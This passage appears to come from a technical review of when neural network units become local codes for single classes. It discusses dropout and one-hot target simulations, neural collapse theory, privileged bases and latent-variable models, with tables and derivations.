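Dropout is a training method that temporarily removes a random share of a layer's units at each step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Gale and colleagues found that high dropout rates encouraged local codes, even though distributed codes have a reputation for surviving this kind of damage.

| Share of hidden units dropped | Networks trained | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
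|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

Their explanation is that dropping 20% of the units always removes 20% of the information in a fully distributed code, whereas a local code stays intact 80% of the time, and duplicates can cover for it when it is dropped. The numbers fit this idea to some extent, since 74 local codes for ten classes means at least some classes had several.

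But duplicates alone would not be enough. If the 74 units were spread evenly over the classes, each class would have about seven, and at 90% dropout all of a class's units would be missing in about 46% of training steps. The network must also have used other units to recognise the class. A simpler reading is that heavy dropout forces each unit to be useful without relying on particular partners, and that responding to a whole block is one way to do this. Heavy dropout doesn't always produce local codes, since at least one network trained with 90% dropout had none.

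*Superposition and Dropout*, a forum post about a different kind of toy network, reports that dropout generally made a network less likely to represent several features with the same units, although the effect reversed under some conditions. In the 2018 simulations, 20% dropout slightly reduced the number of local codes and 50% dropout raised it by about two. Both results suggest that dropout can reduce the sharing of units, but neither suggests a large effect at ordinary rates. AlexNet used 50% dropout in fc6 and fc7, so if the simulations are a guide, dropout should make little difference there.

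### One-hot outputs

Very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer when Gale and colleagues switched to one-hot targets, contrary to what they had feared. They infer that a network benefits from having a few local codes somewhere, so it develops them in the hidden layer mainly when the output layer has none.

The drop is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and it rules out the simple idea that hidden units take on the same form of code as the targets. A plausible explanation is that a hidden unit that responds to only one class is more useful when targets are distributed. Each class then has to switch 25 outputs on and 25 off, and such a unit can push all 50 in the right direction at once. With one-hot targets, it would mainly help one output, which can identify its class from a distributed hidden layer without that help. This explanation is a conjecture, and the experiment changed several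 things besides the form of the code.

The one-hot targets had 10 outputs with 10% of them on, while the distributed targets had 50 with half of them on. With one-hot targets, each hidden unit therefore received error signals from a fifth as many outputs, most of which had a target of zero for any given input. The lengths could be matched at 50 by giving each class five outputs of its own, which would still be a local code, or at 10 by using distributed targets with five outputs on. The paper includes neither condition. A theoretical analysis can use a cleaner comparison, rotating the one-hot targets so that their number and the distances between them stay the same.

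The two tasks also differ in difficulty. If the output units read the input directly, with no hidden layer, a one-hot output would only have to add up one block. The sum would be 50 for members of its class and about 17 for other inputs, with a standard deviation of 3. A distributed output is on for five of the ten classes on average, so it would have to add up about five blocks. The sum would be about 117 for inputs that should switch it on and about 83 for the others, with a standard deviation of 5 for both. The difference between the averages is the same in the two tasks, but the noise is greater for the distributed output. A hidden layer may therefore have less to do when the targets are one-hot.

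Difficulty could also affect the count less directly. Gale and colleagues observed that gaps widened during training as the error fell. If networks with one-hot targets reached a very low error sooner, their weights would have stopped changing much, and some gaps might never have grown past the 0.05 threshold. The paper is not entirely consistent about the effect of training time, reporting in one place that the number of local codes stopped changing once a network classified everything correctly, and in another that longer training produced more of them. Plotting the gaps over time for both kinds of target would show whether one-hot targets prevent local codes from forming or only keep them below the threshold.

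Finally, the one-hot networks did not use softmax. Gale and colleagues left it out because they wanted each network to represent a single layer inside a deeper network. That is reasonable for a middle layer, but the penultimate layer of an image classifier usually feeds a softmax, so the one-hot condition lacks a standard part of the arrangement it is meant to explain.

### From one hidden layer to three depths

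Gale and colleagues combine these results with assumptions about each layer's inputs and outputs to predict where local codes will appear in a deep network. They expect few in the lowest layers, where the inputs are pixels, because local codes disappeared when the shared block became unreliable. Local codes become possible in the middle and higher layers, where the network has re-encoded the input as learned features and members of a class share more of them. The penultimate layer is the exception because it feeds one-hot outputs, which suppressed local codes in the simulation.

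The argument about the lowest layers is the strongest. It assumes only that a unit can't separate a class without some feature that sets the class apart, and the perturbation and density results both support it. However, it is a claim about data rather than about depth as such. In the Iris data set, which gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species, every *setosa* flower has shorter petals than any flower of the other two species. Petal length alone is therefore a selectively off local code for *setosa* in the raw input.

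The simulations show that local codes can form in a layer with invariant features below it and distributed targets above it. But a middle layer of a deep network has no targets of its own. The layer above it is also learning, and the whole network is learning to produce one-hot outputs, so random, fixed patterns over 50 outputs may be a poor substitute for these conditions. Gale and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the inputs. They designed their data to contain a shortcut, which the activations passed between real layers may not have. They did not train a deep network in the study to check.

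The argument is weakest for the penultimate layer, because two of the paper's findings support opposite predictions there. One-hot targets reduced the number of local codes, but clearer shared features increased it, and the penultimate layer should have the clearest shared features of any hidden layer. Combining one-hot targets with the lowest density of random 1s in the data would have given a first answer about which effect is stronger, but the paper reports one-hot results only for the standard data.

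Martin's thesis includes a small test on 27 networks, each with four hidden layers of ReLU units, trained with one-hot targets and softmax on Iris, handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. All hidden layers within a network had the same width, between 5 and 100 units, so differences in width don't affect the comparison between layers. The table gives average scores for "selectively on" units. The gap is zero for any unit whose activations overlap. Precision here is measured over as many of the most activating inputs as the class has members, or over only the active inputs if there are fewer.

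| Hidden layer | Gap | CCMAS | Precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 4 (penultimate) | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

No measure drops in the penultimate layer, and three of the four are highest there. This goes against the prediction, but less decisively than the table suggests, because nearly all the complete separations came from Iris. Across all the networks in that part of the thesis, including those with one hidden layer, 2,800 of 4,194 units in Iris networks separated one species from the others, compared with 6 of 3,529 for digits and 6 of 1,824 for clothing. The rise in the average gap therefore mostly reflects a data set in which one class is separable from the start. For the two harder data sets, strict local codes were so rare that one-hot targets had hardly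 any to suppress.

Martin's result and the 2018 result can also both be right, because Gale and colleagues compared the same layer under two kinds of target, while Martin compared different layers under one kind. One-hot targets could make the penultimate layer less selective than distributed targets would, yet still leave it more selective than the layers below. The 2018 prediction holds only if this suppression is strong enough to outweigh the earlier layers' effect of bringing members of a class together. A network with one hidden layer can't test that, because it has no earlier layers.

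## What theory says about one-hot targets and the penultimate layer

The 2018 evidence against local codes in the penultimate layer came from counting units in small trained networks. Theorists instead work out which arrangement of the layer's activations best fits a set of targets, then ask whether training reaches it. For ReLU units and one-hot targets, several proofs lead to an arrangement in which each unit is active for at most one class. This is nearly the opposite of what Gale and colleagues inferred when one-hot outputs removed most local codes from their networks' hidden layers. However, the proofs rely on strong assumptions, and measurements suggest that trained networks only partly reach this arrangement.

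### Neural collapse

Researchers often keep training a classifier after it stops making mistakes on its training data, because it can still become more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in three families of image classifier on seven data sets, including ImageNet. They recorded the penultimate activations for the training images at intervals.

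Write an image's penultimate activations as a vector $h$ with one entry per unit. Let $\mu_c$ be the average of $h$ over the training images of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the average over all training images. As training went on, four things happened together:

1. The activations for images of one class drew together until they almost coincided with $\mu_c$.
2. The centred means, $\mu_c - \mu_G$, approached equal lengths, and the angles between them approached the widest value that all pairs can share.
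3. The output weights for each class turned towards the centred mean of that class.
4. The network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the image's activations.

The arrangement in step 2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred means is $-1/(C-1)$. The angle is 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten and just over 90° for 1,000.

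A simplex ETF is an orthogonal frame with its average removed. For example, the class means (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) are at right angles. Their average is (⅓,⅓,⅓), and subtracting it gives (⅔,−⅓,−⅓), (−⅓,⅔,−⅓) and (−⅓,−⅓,⅔), which are 120° apart. The argument for single-class units depends on the original means, but Papyan and colleagues measured centred means, so their results don't show whether the original means were at right angles.

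Their results also come from training images late in training, once accuracy on those images had reached 99.6% for ImageNet and 99.9% for the other data sets. The researchers did not use dropout, as AlexNet's designers did, or train on altered copies of the images. New images may not cluster as tightly as those the network has already fitted, so a unit that separates a class perfectly in the training set may not do so on new images.

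### A model with the earlier layers removed

Proving anything about a full deep network is hard, so most of the theory uses the unconstrained features model. As Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, explains, this model "peels away" the earlier layers and treats the penultimate activations as numbers that training can set freely. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any activations for its training examples. With squared error, the quantity to minimise is

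$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert WH + b\mathbf{1}^\top - Y\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2 .$$

Each column of $H$ holds the penultimate activations for one of $N$ training examples, and the matching column of $Y$ holds that example's target. $W$ and $b$ are the output weights and biases, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term is the error. The other terms penalise large weights, activations and biases, and the three $\lambda$s set the strengths of these penalties.

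In the model, each class collapses to a point at the optimum, meaning that all its examples have identical activations. To see why, suppose one unit has activations 1 and 3 for two examples with the same target. Setting both to 2 lowers the sum of their squares from 10 to 8 and cannot raise the total error. The same argument applies to every unit and every pair of examples in a class. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) proves that this collapse occurs for any choice of target vectors when the classes are equally large.

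The arrangement of the class means depends on the output biases. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, showed that with one-hot targets and no biases, the optimal class means form an orthogonal frame. When the biases are learned without a penalty, they form a simplex ETF centered at zero. ReLU units cannot produce a simplex ETF centered at zero, because their activations are never negative and so can average zero only if they are all zero.

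Tirer and Bruna therefore extended the model with another layer of weights and a ReLU, leaving out the biases. They found that the best activations after the ReLU again form an orthogonal frame, but with no negative entries. The proof needs a technical condition on the activations before and after the ReLU, which held in every numerical experiment they ran.

### From right angles to single-class units

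An orthogonal frame with no negative entries has a simple consequence for single units. Let $u$ and $v$ be the mean activations of two classes across $d$ units. If they are at right angles,

$$u \cdot v = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d = 0 .$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so none can cancel another and each must be zero. Each unit therefore has a mean activation of zero for at least one of the two classes. This holds for every pair of classes, so each unit has a non-zero mean for at most one class. A mean of zero implies that every activation was zero, so the unit is silent for all training examples of the other classes.

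The unit is a local code only if every member of its class activates it. Right angles alone do not guarantee this, but collapse does, because all members of a class then have the same activations. Each class must also have at least one such unit, or its mean would be zero everywhere. In a layer of 4,096 units with ten classes, at least ten units would be local codes, and the rest would be duplicates or permanently silent.

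The argument does not work for sigmoid units. Their activations are always above zero, so every term in the dot product of two class means is positive and the means cannot be at right angles. The argument therefore does not cover most of the 2018 simulations.

### A proof for a trained network

The unconstrained features model shows which solution is optimal, but not whether training reaches it from real inputs. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) proved that training does reach it in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, given suitable data and starting weights. For more than two classes, they used one-hot targets with softmax and cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers. They added no penalties on the weights or activations.

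The main assumption is that the data are orthogonally separable, meaning that the dot product of two inputs is positive when they belong to the same class and negative when they don't. For example, (2,1) and (1,2) could form one class, and (−1,−2) and (−2,−1) another.

Much of the result follows from this assumption. In the example, a hidden unit could use the sum of the first class's inputs, (3,3), as its weights. It would then receive 9 for both members of that class and −9 for both members of the other, which the ReLU turns into zero. The same construction works for any orthogonally separable data, so each class has an invariant feature that a single unit can detect from the raw input. The 2018 data also had such a feature but fell outside the theorem, because inputs made of zeros and ones can never give a negative sum of products.

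Min and colleagues then show how training produces these units. While all the weights are still tiny, each hidden unit develops almost independently of the others. Training turns its input weights towards the average input of the class that its output weights favour, and away from the other classes, until the unit is silent for them. Examples of those classes then stop affecting it. They prove that after a finite time each unit is active for every member of one class and silent for all other classes, which is a local code. As training continues, activations for the same class come to point in one direction, though their lengths may still differ, and the class means are at right angles to each other.

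With two classes, random starting weights are very likely to suffice, although some units may become permanently inactive. With more classes, the theorem requires every hidden unit to start with an alignment to one class that is more than twice its alignment with all the others combined. The output weights must already favour the same class. Min and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by copying each unit's starting weights from a training example and its label, which practically makes the unit a class detector before training. For more than two classes, their proof therefore shows that training completes and preserves a preference for one class, but not that such a preference emerges from a random start.

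Their experiments relax some of these conditions. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s, using small random starting weights. After they subtracted the average image, the digits were nearly orthogonally separable. Three directions described the trained hidden activations with an error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the raw images. They also placed a ReLU layer of 1,000 units near the output of a ResNet, a deep image classifier, and measured how close the layer's class means came to an orthogonal frame. They did not report the selectivity of individual units in either case.

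### Collapse without single-class units

For collapse to produce single-class units, the class means must be at right angles and the activations must be non-negative. If activations can be negative, four classes could have the means (1,1,1,1), (1,−1,1,−1), (1,1,−1,−1) and (1,−1,−1,1). All six pairs are at right angles, but no unit singles out a class, because the first unit has the same value for every class and each of the others divides the classes two against two.

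Non-negative activations are not enough either. Take three classes with the means (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). After centring, they form a perfect simplex ETF, but each unit is active for two classes of three. By the strict test, these are selectively off units, since each is silent for exactly one class. With four classes, even those can disappear:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
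| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Centring these means also gives a perfect simplex ETF. But every unit is active for two classes and inactive for the other two, so the layer has no local codes of either kind. A network with output biases can classify from this code as easily as from a code with one unit per class, and the standard measurements of neural collapse are the same for both codes.

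A penalty on activations would still favour single-class units. Suppose a unit has activation 1 for a share $p$ of the classes and 0 for the rest. Its average squared activation is $p$, and its variance across classes, which helps to separate them, is $p(1-p)$. The useful share of the squared activation is therefore $1-p$. With ten classes, that is 90% for a unit active for one class, 50% for a unit active for five and 10% for a unit active for nine. In the table, the shared code needs 1.5 times as much squared activation as one unit per class to separate the classes equally well. It is less clear whether real training favours single-class units in this way. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, point out that the usual penalties apply to a network's weights and not directly to its activations.

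The number of units also sets a limit. An orthogonal frame needs at least one unit per class, and a simplex ETF needs at least one fewer than the number of classes. AlexNet's fc7 layer has enough units for either, but a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word pieces usually has far fewer penultimate units than word pieces. *Linguistic Collapse* adds two other conditions that text does not meet.

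*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists equally common classes and labels without noise among the conditions for neural collapse. Language data meets neither condition, because some words are far more common than others and the same phrase can continue in several ways.

Tight clustering also changes what the strict test measures. Suppose a unit's mean activations for four classes are 1.00, 0.99, 0 and 0. If the classes have collapsed almost to points, every activation for the first class is higher than any for the second, so the unit passes as a local code. Yet it responds almost equally to two classes, and its CCMAS is only about 0.50. In a fully collapsed layer, any unit with a single highest class would pass. A high count of local codes late in training can therefore reflect tight clustering, and a unit's responses to its two highest classes must be compared to determine whether it is selective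 for only one.

In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) checked this more directly. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The standard measures showed strong collapse in the last hidden layer. They also counted the units in that layer that stayed silent for every training example of a class. The fourth column below follows from the number of classes and is not from the paper.

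| Data set | Classes | Units silent for an average class, before → after training | Minimum if each unit served at most one class | Units silent for some classes but not all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 19% → 26% | 90% | 2,446 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 21% → 29% | 90% | 3,230 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 14% → 24% | 90% | 2,082 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20% → 56% | 99% | 4,095 |

Silence increased late in training, as the theory would suggest, but the layers stayed far from one class per unit. On average, a unit was active for seven or eight classes when there were ten, and for 44 when there were 100. These figures probably understate selectivity, because a unit counts as active for a class if it responds even faintly to one image of that class. A unit with activation 1 for its own class and 0.1 for all the others would count as active for every class, despite being strongly selective. The counts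 do rule out the exact arrangement in the proofs, at least for these networks.

### Rotating the targets

If an orthogonal frame is one possible optimum and a simplex ETF another, something must decide between them. In the unconstrained features model, it is the penalty on the output biases. Massion and colleagues start from an earlier theorem for equally large classes and one-hot targets. Let $K$ be the number of classes and $n$ the number of examples in each, and define $c = K\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$, which must be below 1. If $\lambda_b$ is at most $c/(1-c)$, the best class means form a simplex ETF. Above that value, the cosine between any two of them is

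$$-\frac{\beta}{K-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{c}{\lambda_b(1-c)} .$$

As the penalty grows, $\beta$ falls from 1 towards 0. With ten classes, the angle narrows from about 96° when $\beta$ is 1 to 93° when $\beta$ is 0.5, and approaches 90° as the penalty makes the biases useless. Massion and colleagues explain that one-hot targets average $1/K$ in each output, and free biases supply that average, so the activations only have to encode the differences between classes. Without biases, the activations have to supply the average as well.

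All the angles in this theorem are 90° or more, but a ReLU layer's outputs have no negative entries, so two output vectors can never be more than 90° apart. The layer can therefore match the predicted optimum only in the limit where the biases vanish. An orthogonal frame is the widest arrangement a ReLU layer can produce, but the theorem does not establish that it is the best one when the network has free biases, so shared codes like the one in the four-class table remain possible.

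Massion and colleagues also show what happens if one rotates the targets. Rotating the one-hot targets (1,0) and (0,1) by 45°, for instance, gives about (0.71,0.71) and (−0.71,0.71). Each output now takes part in both classes, so the targets are distributed, but their lengths and the angle between them are unchanged. If $Q$ is the rotation, the best output weights change from $W$ to $QW$ and the best biases from $b$ to $Qb$, while the best activations $H$ stay the same. The reason is that

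$$\lVert QWH + Qb\mathbf{1}^\top - QY\rVert = \lVert WH + b\mathbf{1}^\top - Y\rVert ,$$

and rotation leaves the penalties unchanged too. At this optimum, it makes no difference to the penultimate layer whether the targets are one-hot.

For linear outputs, squared error and plain gradient descent, the argument extends to the whole of training. The hidden layer learns from the output errors $E$ only through $W^\top E$. If a rotation $Q$ is applied to both the targets and the starting output weights, this becomes $(QW)^\top QE = W^\top E$, so the hidden layer receives exactly the same updates. If the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with equal variances, every rotation of them is equally likely. One-hot and rotated targets should then produce the same number of local codes on average, for sigmoid as well as ReLU units. The symmetry fails with softmax, which treats each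 output separately, and with training algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one-hot outputs suppress local codes by supplying one. It doesn't contradict the 2018 counts, because Gale and colleagues did not compare one-hot targets with a rotated version of them. If their 50-bit distributed targets were random patterns, two of them would share 12 or 13 of their 25 ones on average, for a cosine of about 0.5, whereas two one-hot targets share none. Biases could remove most of that overlap, since subtracting 0.5 from every output leaves patterns with cosines typically within about 0.14 of zero. These patterns are close to an enlarged and rotated set of one-hot targets. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a large difference between the two conditions, and the drop in local codes needs another explanation, such as the number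 of outputs or the course of training.

The 2018 networks may also not have collapsed. Suppose a fully collapsed layer had ten class means drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in each unit. The highest class would then lead the next by more than 0.05 in about 60% of units, and all of these would have passed the 2018 test. Gale and colleagues usually found local codes in 10% of units or fewer. This is only a hint, because sigmoid units that had saturated near 0 or 1 for several classes could also explain the low count. Measuring the spread within each class would settle the question. The most useful new experiment would train ReLU networks on one-hot targets and on rotated versions of them, and report both clustering and selectivity.

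### Collapse in earlier layers

Collapse is strongest near the output but also occurs in earlier layers. Parker, Onal and colleagues (*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, 2023) found some degree of it in most intermediate layers across a range of networks and data sets, usually increasing with depth. Tirer and Bruna observed that the spread within classes shrank steadily from layer to layer, while the symmetrical arrangement of class means appeared only in the deepest layers. Even in the deepest layers, practical networks usually come close to collapse without reaching it exactly (*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, 2022).

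Gawade, Fischer and colleagues derived a formula for the gradual part of this process in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026). In networks without ReLUs or other non-linear functions, and with inputs that treat all classes alike, each layer multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by the same factor. If the factor were 0.8, five layers would reduce the ratio to about a third of its initial value. In wide networks, the total reduction depends on depth divided by width, so a network twice as wide needs about twice as many layers for the same effect. Networks trained on sampled data followed the rule after the first layers, where the ratio fell more slowly. The formula describes only clustering, because the assumption about the inputs already gives the class means their symmetrical arrangement.

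Depth can also work against the usual form of collapse. Garrod and colleagues analysed the unconstrained features model with several linear layers between the free activations and the output, using cross-entropy without penalties. A simplex ETF for $K$ classes needs $K-1$ independent directions. An arrangement with only $r$ directions can pass larger signals through the same layers, because it concentrates the weights' strength. With $L$ layers of weights after the free activations, the size of its output scores relative to those of the simplex ETF is

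$$\left(\frac{K-1}{r}\right)^{L/2} .$$

For ten classes, five directions and four such layers, the scores are about 3.2 times as large. This increase can outweigh the smaller angles between classes, and the simplex ETF is no longer the best arrangement once there are at least three such layers and four classes. With very many layers, the best arrangement in the family studied puts the classes at the corners of a regular polygon. Each of the ten classes would then be only 36° from its neighbours, so the argument that right angles lead to single-class units would not apply.

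Garrod and colleagues also found an opposing effect. In wide networks with random starting weights, early training moves towards the simplex ETF, which may be why researchers see this structure so often in practice. Their analysis does not cover ReLUs between the layers, so it cannot show which effect is stronger in a network like AlexNet.

These studies support Gale and colleagues' assumption that members of a class become more alike as a network processes them. But that similarity can lie in a direction that involves hundreds of units, and in a linear network, clustering increases with depth even though nothing favours individual units over combinations of them. In the four-layer networks in Martin's thesis, units in later layers separated the classes better. This could therefore mean that more units coded for a single class, or only that each class had become more compact.

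## Why a code lines up with single units at all

A layer can carry a category perfectly even if no single unit stands for it. Suppose unit 1 has activation 1 whenever a photograph contains a Monarch, and unit 2 has activation 1 whenever it contains a school bus. One can treat each pair of activations as a point on a plane and turn the plane by 45°:

| Photograph contains | Units 1 and 2, before | Units 1 and 2, after |
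|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A Monarch | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| A school bus | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Before the rotation, unit 1 is a local code for photographs with a Monarch. After the rotation, neither unit is, because unit 1 has the same activation for "both" as for "neither", and unit 2 has the same activation for a Monarch as for a bus. The layer still carries the same information, because adding the two new activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives 1 for every photograph with a Monarch and 0 for the rest. Units in the next layer already compute weighted sums like this, so they can use either code.

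A layer's activation space can be rotated in infinitely many ways, and hardly any of them align a category with a single unit. Neural collapse doesn't change this, because compact classes at right angles to each other can still point in any direction. Something must therefore favour single units over mixtures for a local code to appear.

### The privileged basis

In a network that computed only weighted sums, single units would have no special role. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. For any rotation $O$,

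$$W_2W_1x = (W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x ,$$

so the second layer can undo whatever rotation the first one applies, and the output stays the same.

An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the absolute value as an example, which two ReLU units can compute as $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Rotating the units' inputs, $x$ and $-x$, by 45° before the ReLU turns them into $1.41x$ and 0. Both units then output 0 for every negative $x$, so later layers receive the same input for −1 as for −2.

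A privileged basis is a set of directions that a network's design treats differently from others. In most networks, these directions are the individual units. Activation functions are one possible source of a privileged basis. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, lists others, including normalisation, starting weights, the training algorithm and the form of the output.

A privileged basis explains why individual units matter, but not why any of them should represent a category. Both units in the absolute-value network are necessary, but neither represents a category. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for language models, where a unit can carry more information about a feature than a random direction does and still respond to several features.

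### Moving the privileged directions

In an ordinary network, the privileged directions, along which the activation function acts, coincide with the units, so it is hard to tell whether activations line up with the units or with those directions. Bird separated the two by building activation functions that act along other directions. In one 24-unit network, he applied tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, along 48 directions, most of which differed from the units.

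To find out where the activations pointed, he took two privileged directions and turned an arrow of length 1 through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle $\theta$, he counted the share of activation vectors that pointed nearly the same way as the arrow:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of vectors } d \text{ with } \hat d \cdot \hat b(\theta) \ge \epsilon}{\text{number of all vectors}} .$$

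Here $\hat b(\theta)$ is the arrow and $\hat d$ is the activation vector for one image, scaled to length 1. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, a vector counts if it lies within about 26° of the arrow. If the activations cluster around privileged directions, the share of vectors that count rises as the arrow approaches each of those directions and falls as it moves away. Bird repeated this for every pair of privileged directions.

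He trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs, with no class targets. The layer he measured had no activation function directly before it, so any clustering had to come from the learned weights rather than from tanh.

After training, but not before, activations clustered around the privileged directions or directly opposite them. In some planes, up to about 90% of the images fell within the spotlight. In a network with 10 units and 20 privileged directions, activations did not cluster around the units themselves or around random directions. These results suggest that activations line up with units in ordinary networks because the activation function acts on each unit separately.

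Moving the privileged directions does not show what happens without any. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, therefore compared ordinary tanh with an "isotropic" version that treats all directions alike:

$$\text{ordinary: } (\tanh x_1, \tanh x_2, \dots) \qquad \text{isotropic: } \tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} .$$

Ordinary tanh turns (3, 1) into about (1.00, 0.76), which changes its angle to the first axis from 18° to 37°. The isotropic version gives about (0.95, 0.32), which is shorter but points the same way. Activations tended to form separate clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay spread out with the isotropic version. Bird found the same contrast with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. In preliminary results, clustering was associated with less accurate reconstruction,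 so the clustering may be a side effect of the activation function that doesn't help with the task.

The evidence that these directions stand for categories is weaker. Bird picked a few directions in a CIFAR autoencoder by hand and describes them as "grandmother neurons". One had strongly negative activations for ships and aeroplanes and positive ones for frogs, horses and trucks, which he interprets as woodland versus sky or water. Another was positive for dogs, frogs and cats but also for cars, and he suggests that it responds to eyes and to headlights that resemble them. He acknowledges that these readings are subjective and that some directions showed no such differences between categories. Both directions respond to several categories, so neither is a local code for a single category.

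This fits the face simulations by Vankov and Bowers, where person units appeared only when all photographs of a person shared a target. An autoencoder has a separate target for each image. Activations can apparently line up with privileged directions without class targets, but those directions may then have little to do with the categories people would choose.

### One unit per latent variable

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out when it is optimal for each unit to carry a single feature. They describe data in terms of latent variables, the hidden quantities that determine what an image looks like. For a butterfly, these might include the amount of orange on the wings and the thickness of the black veins. A class is a group of images that share a label and tend to have certain amounts of each latent variable.

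In the main setting, one picks a class and then draws each latent variable from an exponential distribution whose mean depends on the class and the variable. Small values are therefore common and large ones rare. An unknown function turns the variables into an image, from which the network must predict the class. The network ends in a linear output layer with softmax.

Zhou and Klindt first prove that if the layer below the output has at least as many units as there are latent variables, its best activations are weighted sums of those variables. (It may also carry anything else in directions that the output ignores.) This leaves the rotation problem unsolved, since a weighted sum can mix any number of variables. They then add three conditions:

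- The layer has exactly as many units as there are latent variables.
- Activations are never negative, and their variance within each class is fixed.
- Among equally accurate solutions, training picks the one with the smallest average squared activation, which they call an energy constraint.

Under these conditions, each unit's activation is proportional to exactly one latent variable.

A calculation with two latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 1 and variance 1, shows why a code lines up with single units. A unit's energy, or average squared activation, is its variance plus the square of its mean, so a unit that copies $z_1$ has energy $1 + 1 = 2$. A unit that carries $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt 2$ has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its energy is $1 + 2 = 3$. The difference $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt 2$ would have an energy of only 1, but it is sometimes negative, and adding a constant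 can't fix this because $z_2$ has no upper limit. The ban on negative activations and the energy constraint therefore leave only the unit that copies $z_1$.

In simulations, every version of the network recovered the latent variables as weighted sums. Single units matched single variables only when the network had ReLU outputs and the variables were exponentially distributed. This match developed slowly, but faster with a penalty on the weights. Moderate departures from some of the other assumptions did little harm, but allowing negative latent variables made the match much worse.

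When a layer has fewer units than there are latent variables, the best activations are generally not even weighted sums of those variables. Zhou and Klindt tested this with eight latent variables and layers of two to ten units. With fewer than eight units, a network that could compute non-linear functions of the variables did better than one that could compute only weighted sums, and with eight or more, both were nearly perfect. They also analyse a setting in which the labels depend on the latent variables only through certain mixtures. The code there is distributed, with each unit carrying a mixture, but a separate decoding step can recover the variables if only a few are active at a time.

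The proof offers an explanation for grandmother cells that code for latent variables, but not for ones that code for classes. It requires more classes than latent variables, so every class cannot have its own variable. The exponential distributions also start at zero for every class, so classes overlap on every unit. Suppose a latent variable averages 4 for one class and 0.25 for another. Among 50 images of each, the lowest value in the first class would be about 0.08 on average, and the highest in the second about 1.1. With only these two classes, the unit would have a CCMAS of 0.88 but fail the strict test.

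Nobody knows the true latent variables of a photograph, so Zhou and Klindt tested a consequence of the theory on real networks. If two networks have both recovered the same variables, a unit that clearly encodes one of them should have a counterpart in the other network. Zhou and Klindt automatically scored each unit's interpretability and measured its highest correlation with any unit in the other network. The two measures were positively related for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision networks, and more weakly for three language models. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations between the two measures were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant.

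These results are compatible with the theory but don't test its conditions. Units that detect simple things such as colours and edges might be easy to interpret and easy to find in another network, whatever the number of latent variables or the penalty on activations.

### Do separately trained networks agree on their units?

If individual units matter, two networks that start from different random weights might still end up with units that respond to the same things. An early study, *Convergent Learning* (2015), found that some features reappeared reliably in several networks and others did not. Groups of units in different networks often carried the same information but distributed it differently across individual units.

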